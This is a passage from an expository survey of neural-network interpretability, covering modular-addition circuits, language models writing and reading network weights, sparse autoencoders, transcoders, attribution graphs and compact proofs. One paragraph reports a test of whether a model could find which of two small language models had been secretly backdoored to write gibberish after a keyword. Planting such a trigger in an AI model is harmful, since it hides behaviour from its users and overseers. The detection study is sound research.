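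Nanda's team found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse, but removing everything else did not. During training, the network first memorised its training pairs, and its accuracy on other pairs rose sharply only thousands of steps later. The explanation let the researchers measure how much of the circular method was present during training, and they found that it had been growing steadily long before accuracy rose.

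The account didn't say exactly how ReLU units multiply two numbers. Andrey Gromov avoided this problem in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) by studying a network whose units square their inputs. Since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², a square contains a product, and suitable weights can cancel the other two terms. Gromov derived a formula for weights that perform modular addition, and showed that training finds very similar ones. Anyone can use the formula to build a working network for this task without training it or copying weights. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained the ReLU case, in which the units together approximate an integral, each contributing one thin slice of the area.

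### Two ways to add

Other networks learn modular addition perfectly by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described this second method, which they called the "Pizza", and named the method discussed above the "Clock".

A Pizza network also places its two numbers around a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them. Seen from the centre, this point lies in the direction (x + y)/2 or directly opposite, and doubling that angle gives x + y. The point's distance from the centre is |cos((x − y)/2)|, and its direction is hard to read when that distance is very small, a weakness that Clock networks don't have. At frequency 14, the distance is 0.82 for 100 and 50, but only 0.014 for 100 and 96, which are almost opposite each other on the circle. This frequency therefore contributes almost nothing for 100 and 96, and the network has to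 rely on its other frequencies.

The two accounts therefore predict different patterns of confidence, even when a network gets every answer right. The difference between the two numbers affects a Pizza network's confidence but not a Clock network's. Zhong's team found that networks with ordinary attention learned the Clock, while networks that had to give every position equal attention learned the Pizza. As they gradually varied the architecture between these two designs, the learned method changed quite abruptly.

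Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, in which the network makes several rough estimates of the answer at different frequencies and combines them. Even if this is true, the two methods still differ. The abstract version might be enough to explain why modular addition is learnable, but predicting which sums will fail when a frequency is damaged requires knowing which of the two methods the network uses.

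### Two explanations of one network

A single network can also have more than one explanation that passes the usual tests. Suppose a network has to answer yes if exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1, and no if both are 0 or both are 1. Two hidden units are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)
h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network answers yes if h₁ − 2h₂ is greater than 0. One explanation is that h₁ counts the 1s and h₂ cancels the count when it reaches two. Another is that h₁ records whether there is at least one 1 and h₂ records whether there are two, so the network computes "at least one, and not both". Researchers often test such explanations by replacing a unit's value with the value it has for a different input. Here both explanations correctly predict the network's answer after every replacement. They differ on whether the values 1 and 2 mean different things in h₁, but replacing one with the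 other never changes the answer.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained very small networks on logical tasks like this one and went through the possible explanations by computer. Many subsets of a network's parts reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A single subset could often be interpreted as several arrangements of logic gates, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

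That seems acceptable in the example, where the choice doesn't affect anything anyone could want to predict. It is more of a problem if two accounts agree on every test so far but disagree about a new input. A successful rebuild shows that the account describes one way to do the task, but further experiments on the original network are needed to show that it works that way.

### Extracting a program automatically

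Nanda's analysis of one small network took experts a great deal of work, so other researchers have tried to automate the job. In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT trained recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of internal numbers, on 62 simple tasks. Their method looks for networks whose internal numbers can be translated into whole numbers or bits, searches for a formula that describes each update, and writes the result as a Python program. It produced a correct program for 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 solved 30 of the tasks, writing its programs without access to the networks.

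The method doesn't work on networks that store their information less neatly, as many larger ones may. By 2026 researchers had begun using language models to write networks neat enough to translate back.

### Networks written by language models

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In *weight-space programming*, a general-purpose language model reads or writes a network's weights directly, working from a description in words and without gradient descent. Others took up the method within days. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), for example, describes networks written this way that steer a real tractor.

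Takehi's team gave GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of a simplified version of Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights in one reply, with no way to run or test it. The network scored 517, while one of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. Goworek and colleagues pointed out that the trained network was probably a weak comparison, since another group had trained one that scored 679, though perhaps under different conditions. They repeated the experiment three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. They also asked for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515, so Astra was not just remembering published weights.

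They then gave two language models the weights of one Breakout network and the game's rules and code, and asked each to translate the network into a Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. Both models also gave the same account of how the network works. It ignores the bricks. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four compute the column where it will land after any bounces off the walls, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

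This satisfies a very demanding test of understanding, but the network contained a program from the start. Astra used only 815 weights and left the rest at zero. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all of its weights, most of them small. Earlier language models could also write a good Breakout program before they could write a good network, which suggests that the new skill is translating programs into weights.

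Experiments in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) support this. They tested language models on 20 families of previously unpublished games. With the architecture fixed in advance, the best model's networks solved new levels in 56 percent of attempts, while the Python programs written by the four strongest models did so in 97 to 100 percent. When the models could design their own networks, 93 percent of the weights they chose were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Lehmann calls these networks "programs in network form". The best model's designs also did not train like ordinary networks, learning to solve levels in only 1 percent of attempts when started from random weights.

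### Rebuilding from 200 words

The most direct test of rebuilding from an explanation comes from *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and several universities. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write small transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and four language tasks. Claude could run and revise each network but not train it. A model then described the best network for each task in at most 200 words, and a new session that had never seen the network rebuilt it from the description and the task.

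One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The network used a version of Euclid's method, which repeatedly replaces a pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). Starting from 48 and 18, the pairs are (30, 18), (12, 18), (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Three ReLU units are enough for each step:

|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)
min(A, B) = ReLU(B) − ReLU(B − A)

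The first line is again the two-unit network for absolute values. The whole network repeats one block of three units 1,000 times, which is just enough for the inputs 999 and 1. We can therefore also use the description to predict where the method would fail. Given 1,500 and 1, the network would reach only (500, 1) after 1,000 repeats.

The rebuilt networks for the 13 algorithmic tasks got every answer right on 2,000 new examples per task. But this accuracy is weak evidence that the descriptions helped, because the original sessions had solved the same tasks without one. As a control, other sessions built networks without a description. These networks had on average 2,043 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 1.74 times for the networks built from descriptions. So the 200-word descriptions conveyed how the originals worked, at least well enough for sessions to build networks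 of similar size.

On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. Their individual predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 without a description. The originals were fairly crude. The one that classified film reviews as positive or negative looked for 1,515 word patterns and counted praise as criticism if it followed a word like "not". Another network, built to recognise paraphrases, did worse than always giving the most common answer.

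Mehta and colleagues also had a language model write a program that predicts activity in people's visual cortex from the pictures they see. The program had 865 lines and computed 9,996 features. New sessions that received a 185-word summary of it wrote programs that predicted the measured activity nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.451 compared with 0.488 for the original.

These results show that short explanations can be enough to rebuild a network written to be readable. The model that wrote the network was instructed to prefer structure that people can understand, and a second model checked for this. Gradient descent has no such requirement, so the experiment is little evidence that a network trained for the same task would have a 200-word description.

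### A network that plays Go

Go is a harder case because Lillicrap and Kording used it as their example of a skill with no short description. Takehi's team had Astra write a network for Go on a 9 × 9 board. Kundu repeated this with Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote a network with 1,480,274 weights, at least 98 percent of which are zero.

The network has six hidden layers. The first five mostly pass the position of the stones along unchanged, while another 81 units keep a running score for a move at each point of the board. Every layer adds bonuses or penalties to these scores, first for capturing stones and saving one's own, then for the shapes that stones make and their distance from the edge.

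Go players capture a stone by filling all the empty points next to it. In the simplest case, the opponent has a single stone in the middle of the board, and the network is considering a move at one of the four points beside it. A unit can recognise a capture by computing

ReLU(s + m − 3)

where s is 1 if the opponent's stone is there, and m is the number of its other three neighbours that the network's own stones occupy. The result is 1 if all three are occupied, meaning that the move captures the stone, and 0 otherwise. The actual network uses exact thresholds of this kind for groups of up to three stones.

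Claude wrote the first version without seeing it play. It won 93.8 and 87.5 percent of 128 games against two small trained networks, and 85.2 percent against a trained network of its own size. Further versions, which Claude could test on 10, 25 or 50 batches of games, did not get reliably better. In the longest run, Claude reported that every version it tried won about 85 to 90 percent of games.

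The opponents were weak. Kundu had trained the equal-sized network on 710,000 games, while its counterpart in the MIT experiment trained on 20 million. A simple program that captures when it can, and otherwise plays at random while avoiding two obvious kinds of blunder, won 42 percent of its games against Kundu's network. Astra's network beat the MIT group's stronger opponent after 50 batches of test games, but that opponent was also a small network that had trained only by playing against itself.

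The result shows that a short account of Go can be of some use, since rules that fit on a page, written as weights, beat several trained networks. But Lillicrap and Kording's claim was about the heavy tail of further rules, and it would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, in which a few rules beat beginners and then progress plateaus. Claude itself noted that the network can't judge whether a surrounded group of stones will live or die, a large omission because players need to do this in almost every serious game. A better test would be to play such a network against a strong Go program on a full 19 × 19 board and measure how much longer the network's description has to become for each improvement.

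### Reading and repairing trained networks

Language models do much worse with networks they did not write. Kundu gave Claude the middle layers of three small transformers, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on English. In all 15 attempts, Claude correctly found the attention head that continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it last time, but it also answered every time that the training text was English. Its own analysis of the Python network had found signs of a much larger set of characters, as expected from computer code, but it explained them away. Likewise, it concluded that a network trained to draw circles drew handwritten digits, which are often used to train small image networks.

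So Claude could often identify structure in the weights, but when it had to say where the structure came from, it tended to give the most common answer in general. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly describes another model's reading of weights as "local arithmetic plus priors".

Goworek and colleagues found a related weakness by training networks on custom games. In one, moles pop up from nine holes and the player has to walk to a mole and hit it. Astra found the nine holes from the weights and named the game correctly every time, but its explanation had the player collecting moles by stepping on them. It recovered where things are on the board, which a simple heat map of the first layer also shows, but missed what one of the actions does. In another experiment, it had to identify which of two small language models had been secretly trained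 to write gibberish after a certain keyword. It picked the right one in all 10 runs when the poisoned text was mixed in throughout training, but it never found the keyword.

A language model can even repair a network without understanding it. Kundu trained one network to drive a car up a hill and another to land a spacecraft, in ways that made both fail every time. Claude fixed the first completely in its best attempt, and the second in 86 percent of test runs. It correctly diagnosed what was wrong, for instance that the car always pushed right, but none of its ten repairs corrected the method the network had learned. Instead, Claude wrote a textbook solution into a few units, and in nine cases it disconnected the trained ones.

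Editing a language model requires a bit more understanding. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. Kundu, working with Claude, raised it from 6.7 to 58.1 percent. The unedited model usually repeated itself until it ran out of space, but every answer it finished was correct. The edits mostly stopped the repetition. In Kundu's version, more than a quarter of the improvement was equivalent to making the model's choice of words more random, which anyone can do by changing a setting. Making such an edit requires understanding the fault, but not how the model does mathematics. On a second small model that rarely repeated itself, neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that helped.

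*WeightBench* (2026), which presents a set of tests for weight-space programming, concludes that language models can write working networks from scratch but "still lack the precision" to repair or compress large language models without doing damage elsewhere.

### When the weights contain the answer

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, in which Astra attempted WEBench, a collection of 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and could run a network up to 50 times, but could not train anything. It solved 83 percent of the problems.

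In 448 of the problems, the weights and the instructions determine the answer completely. For example, Astra might have to find the largest output a network can produce when each input is between −1 and 1, or write a network that follows a given program for 100,000 steps. Astra solved all 448 of these, and 256 of another 271 problems whose instructions also stated the statistical assumptions it needed.

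The remaining 742 depended on real data that Astra could not see, and it solved 514 (69 percent) of them. In one, it had to change a network that recognises 20 breeds of pet so that it mistook one breed for another but treated the rest as before. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani then tested the edited network on new photographs. Of Astra's 243 failures in the whole collection, 241 involved networks with trained weights, and 228 of those also depended on unseen data.

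To find out where Astra would start to fail, the designers kept making some kinds of problem harder, so the percentages describe only these problems. An answer counted as a failure only if somebody had shown that the permitted methods could solve the problem. In five groups of problems, a program of 2 to 30 lines could solve most cases. Where the researchers examined Astra's mistakes, it had relied on an unchecked assumption, such as that two networks with similar weights behave alike. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on a sample of the hardest problems.

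Even so, the division makes sense. Without knowing which numbers people will type in, someone can prove that the two-unit network returns the absolute value of every number. But an edited network's rate of mistaking beagles for basset hounds depends partly on what photographs of beagles look like, and the weights are only indirect evidence of that. An explanation of how a trained network behaves in use therefore has to include some facts about the world, however well it describes the weights.

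## Replacing parts of large language models with explained parts

Researchers have written out some small networks from an explanation, but nobody can do this for a large language model. Jonas and Kording's test of whether we understand a brain region is whether a synthetic component could replace it. Researchers can still apply this test to one part of a language model by replacing it with a version they can explain and measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

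### Loss recovered

The usual score compares three losses. L_original is the loss of the intact model. L_removed is its loss without the part, usually with the part's output set to zero. L_replaced is its loss with the explained version in place. The share of loss recovered is

(L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original)

which is 1 if the explained version works as well as the original part, and 0 if it is no better than nothing.

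Suppose the intact model is Chinchilla, with a predicted loss of 1.94, and removing the part raises the loss to 11.94. That is about as bad as giving every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 the same probability. If the explained version brings the loss down to 2.44, it recovers 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95 percent. But according to Hoffmann's formula, 2.44 is the loss of a model with 1.75 billion weights trained on 35 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 40 times as many weights and trained on 40 times as much text, so its training took about 1,600 times as much computation. The score is high only because the broken model is so bad that even a much weaker model than Chinchilla is a big improvement on it.

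Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced GPT-4's internal activity at one point in the network with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it and recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. The resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing. The researchers consider this comparison a more natural way to report the result than the percentage of loss recovered.

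Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the new part works the same way as the old one, because loss recovered measures only how well the outputs match. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) call this match between outputs *behavioural faithfulness* and distinguish it from *explanatory faithfulness*, which concerns the internal steps. An exact copy of the part would score 1 without explaining anything, so the score is useful only if people understand the replacement better than the original.

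### Sparse autoencoders

The replacement in GPT-4 was a *sparse autoencoder*. Between any two layers, a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers for each token, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary:

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Here x is the list of activations, each d is the fixed pattern of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. On any one token, nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for mostly by reading the text that activates it.

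Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three features: "French" (1, 0), "question" (0, 1) and "computer code" (−0.7, −0.7). If the autoencoder can use only one feature at a time, it rewrites the list (2.9, 0.2) as 2.9 × "French", with an error of (0, 0.2). In the replacement test, the model's later layers receive (2.9, 0) instead of the original list. The error is small, but if a later layer relies on the second number to tell whether the text is a question, the model will get that wrong.

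The autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Larger dictionaries left smaller errors, but the curve describing this trend fitted the data much better with a constant term, which suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. A very small error can also be a bad sign. The OpenAI team pointed out that an infinitely large dictionary could contain a separate feature for every possible list of activations, and so reconstruct everything perfectly while revealing no structure.

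Loss recovered also overstates how well people understand the model. When researchers run a model through an autoencoder, they pass on the features' exact activity, not the activity someone would predict from the features' labels. If a feature labeled "French" is active only on French recipes, the inaccurate label doesn't change the score.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network's activity contains at one point, but not how the network computes it. In a transformer, blocks of neurons called MLPs process the information that attention heads have brought to each token. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input using a sparse set of features, so it can replace the MLP.

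In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer language model with transcoders. The transcoders had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The team tested this *replacement model* on varied prompts, using only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The two models' top predictions matched in 50 percent of these cases. The transcoders' average error was about 11.5 percent in the small model and 21.7 percent in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model for which the team used 30 million features. Errors in early layers also disturb all later layers.

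To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoders' errors back in as constants and hold fixed which tokens each attention head attends to. The replacement model's output then matches the original's exactly, and the input to every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions. The correction guarantees that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Testing the graph requires changing something in the original model and checking whether the graph predicts the effect.

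For example, they asked Haiku for 36 + 59. One path in the graph works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which favours answers ending in 5. Another path estimates that the sum is around 92. Together, the two paths give 95. The team then reversed the activity of the "ends in 6" features. As the graph implied, this disrupted the last digit but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. So the graph correctly predicted which path would fail, but it didn't reliably predict the wrong answer that resulted.

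In a more general check, the team switched off features and measured the effect on other features. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later, because the differences between the two models compound.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that attribution graphs gave the same group satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Many of the failures involve attention. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the model's answer, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. When Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced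 its answer, "B", to the letter beside 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another case, the model refused a deliberately scrambled request for password-stealing software. The team could not trace why, because almost everything active on the scrambled words was unexplained error.

Even a successful graph takes work to read. After pruning, it often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and the team sorts the features into groups by hand. The transcoders may also have simplified the steps the original model takes. With one type of transcoder, the graph for a question about Copenhagen contained a long chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. With the type the team preferred, all the Copenhagen features in this chain collapsed into the first layer. The second graph is easier to follow, but if the features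 do reinforce each other in the original model, it shows the wrong steps.

### Attention heads written as programs

Transcoders leave attention unexplained, but Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied it separately in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They recorded how the attention heads of several language models behave on simple children's stories. For every word in a sentence, a head divides its attention among the words up to that point. The researchers gave a summary of these patterns to another language model, which wrote short Python programs to reproduce them from the text alone. The 1,664 programs cost about $150 in total.

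To score each program, they took the smaller of the real and predicted attention for each pair of words, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger values. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous word and 0.2 to the first word of the sentence. A program that puts all the attention on the previous word scores 0.8/(1 + 0.2), or 67 percent. The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head, as it was for 96 percent of heads in GPT-2. Many heads evidently follow a few common patterns.

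Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of attention patterns, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. They could replace the patterns of 30 to 40 percent of the heads without a significant drop in scores on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. On the children's stories, replacing 25 percent raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by ln 1.16, or about 0.15.

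The multiple-choice result is less impressive than it sounds, because models can often work without the same heads. When the researchers deleted the heads instead of replacing them with programs, GPT-2 scored almost the same as with the programs until about half of its heads were gone. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the scores diverged after about a third. Many of the best-fitting programs attend mostly to the first token, which some heads seem to do when they have nothing useful to contribute. Each test also had only 200 questions, so chance could easily shift a score by three or four points and hide a modest loss.

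Text prediction is better evidence. Programs did less damage than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and in Llama-3B, the largest of the models. Programs of the wrong kind multiplied perplexity more than tenfold within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads replaced, so the right programs must have captured something about what these heads attend to. But a substantial fraction of heads had no program that scored at least 60 percent, and the researchers mainly attribute the decline in test scores to these heads when they replaced more of the model's heads.

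A program also replaces only half of what a head does, determining which words the head attends to while the original weights still determine what information the head copies from them. Ameisen and colleagues instead explained what moves through the model and took the attention patterns as given. Combining both kinds of replacement in one model would be a much harder test than either alone.

### Transformers trained to be readable

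Researchers can also train a network so that its own parts are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with dozens of others.

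The team wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They froze as much of the network as they could at its average activity while keeping the loss on the task at or below 0.15, or about an 86 percent probability for the right answer. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well. When the team disabled only the circuit, the model did very badly at the task.

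In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other points where the network reads or writes a number) and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text ends, an attention head locates the token that activated the first neuron and copies the second neuron's value there, which determines the closing mark. A programmer could easily rebuild the circuit from this description.

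The explanation of the circuit for nested lists, like Galileo's theory of projectiles, predicted something that nobody had used to construct it. In Python, a list within a list ends with two closing brackets, so the model has to track how deeply nested the list is. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues tried long lists, and the model did fail to close both brackets, as did dense models of similar ability. They could also make the model close two brackets on a flat list by putting stray open brackets in a comment before it.

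These readable sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of the same ability. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and doubts that such networks will ever be nearly as efficient as dense ones. They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with a translator between their activations at every layer. Changing the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark, and translating that change to the dense model, made the dense model much more likely to use the other mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

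A circuit for one task also doesn't cover everything its parts do. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore looked for descriptions of single weights that hold on all kinds of text. They deleted one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for where the deletion mattered, and then restored the weight only in those places. For the rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent. The rule also had to keep working on ten new samples of text.

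In the OpenAI model, 15 percent of the nonzero weights had a rule that passed, compared with 9.6 percent in another sparse model and 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model, the figure was 0.4 percent. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the most readable of these models, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description of when they matter. Such a description also falls short of explaining what a weight does.

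### Proofs as a measure of understanding

All of these scores come from tested text, and a replacement that works on a million sentences could still fail on the next one. A mathematical proof can cover every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the better people understand a network, the shorter they should be able to make a proof that it performs well.

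Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent across the networks. It takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of how the network works.

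The researchers also worked out how the networks do the task. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number that is smaller by one, and then copies whatever it attends to. Given 10, 50, 3 and 49, it puts about 77 percent of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so the network answers 50. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

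Someone who knows this can check far fewer cases. One proof treats the head's two jobs separately, considers only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst case for everything else. It needs about 2²⁵ operations, 4 million times fewer than running every input, and guarantees at least 95.3 percent accuracy. A proof that relies on more of the explanation needs only 2²¹ operations but guarantees just 70.2 percent.

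The networks are as accurate as before, but the guarantee is weaker because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network favours the right answer by 5 points, and each unexplained part can shift the result by up to 1 point in either direction. With three unexplained parts, the right answer still wins by at least 2 points, but with six, the wrong answer could win by 1 point if every shift went against the right one. In practice the shifts would mostly cancel out, but a proof can't use that fact without an explanation of why they cancel.

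In a deep network, the worst-case error grows with every layer, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. If every layer can double the existing error and adds a new error of 1 percent, the worst case after n layers is 2ⁿ − 1 percent. That is 7 percent after three layers and 1,023 percent after ten, which is too large to guarantee anything.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes this problem in a real language model. It presents a way to construct such proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes all of a network's layers at once. The main test was on a model that writes children's stories and has 33 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The method gave a meaningful guarantee for a single MLP layer, but the errors were too large for it to guarantee anything about the whole model.

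A strong guarantee from a short proof would be excellent evidence of understanding, since it seems unlikely that anyone could get one by luck. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of ignorance. Physicists couldn't pass this test for a gas, because the laws of motion don't strictly rule out all the air in a room collecting in one corner, but they understand gases well enough to know that this is extremely improbable. Researchers might likewise find a good argument that the unexplained parts of a network almost always cancel out, but so far they mostly have only the observation that the network works.

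### If every neuron had one job

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers had given up on reading neurons directly. Cammarata argues that the cause was a few ordinary problems in early networks. In InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to a design that overloaded the later layers and to weak tools for studying them. In networks with more modern designs but the same size and training images, 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

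In November 2026, two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes a neuron active and what it adds to the model's running activity. Each neuron always adds the same pattern of numbers, scaled by how active it is. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text: text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text asking who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Its description in the Transluce collection, which covers only when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John.

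In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons by what the neurons appeared to do and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

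Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs at once. For each token, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects sections containing 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the strongest 320 and set the others to zero. inneratom-ai reports that this raised the loss by 2.9 percent. Even a rise that small can matter. It would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.99, which by Hoffmann's formula is about the loss of a model with half the weights and half the training data, so the weaker neurons must be doing something useful. The experiment shows that the strongest neurons carry most of the information, but it doesn't show that anyone can explain that information, because those neurons kept their real activity.

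If Cammarata is right, researchers may soon have a good parts list for a large language model. That would be a considerable achievement, but they would still not know how the parts work together. The "John" neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but it doesn't explain how the model recognised the password tool or why "John" scored higher than every other candidate word. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons stand for something related to the fact, so their labels are informative, but the labels don't show which combinations of neurons would be enough to change the answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and any pair might interact. Neuron labels also don't explain why an attention head attends to one word rather than another.

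Gauderis and colleagues add that if researchers have divided a network into the wrong parts, even perfect descriptions of those parts won't explain the whole. Cammarata's evidence suggests that neurons are a better division than most researchers had thought. Researchers could test this by applying the replacement test to the descriptions themselves: predicting each neuron's activity from its description, running the model on the predictions, and measuring how much ability was left. The Transluce descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with neurons' real activity. Squaring this gives 0.37, so a typical description accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in its neuron's activity, and the other 63 percent would go into the model as error.

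## How much understanding a given purpose requires, and who must have it

A description that misses 63 percent of a neuron's activity can be good enough, depending on what people want to do with the model. Few people need to rebuild a model or predict everything it does, and nobody today could do either for a large model from an explanation. Requiring both may therefore be the wrong standard for most purposes.

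### Steps that nobody can survey

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know every element of it that matters to what she is trying to find out. He was writing about computer simulations, which take far more steps than anyone can follow. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if human limitations prevent her from ever knowing all of those elements.

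Humphreys's definition covers only the elements that matter, and which ones matter depends on the question. If every arithmetic operation mattered, a language model would seem to qualify easily. Llama-3.1-8B performs about 16 billion multiplications and additions for every token, and a person checking one per second without a break would need about 500 years to check them all. But an accountant using a spreadsheet doesn't need to track the huge number of transistors that switch when it adds up a column. When the question is how OpenAI's sparse transformer closes a quotation mark, the elements that matter are the circuit's 12 nodes and 9 connections, which anyone can survey in a few minutes. For most of what a large model does, nobody yet knows which steps matter or how many of them there are.

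Kathleen Creel argued in 2020 that a computer system can be transparent in three ways. *Functional transparency* is knowing the algorithm, such as the rules by which a payroll program calculates tax. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. This third kind matters because a correct program can still give a wrong answer on faulty hardware. In 1994, for example, owners of Intel's Pentium chip learned that it got some divisions slightly wrong.

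Programmers usually know a program's algorithm well but know little about its individual runs. With a language model, this is nearly reversed. Anyone who has the weights can record every intermediate number in a run. The code is also easy to inspect, since a few hundred lines are enough to run a transformer, but it contains only instructions for multiplying by the weights. For most abilities, nobody knows what algorithm the weights implement.

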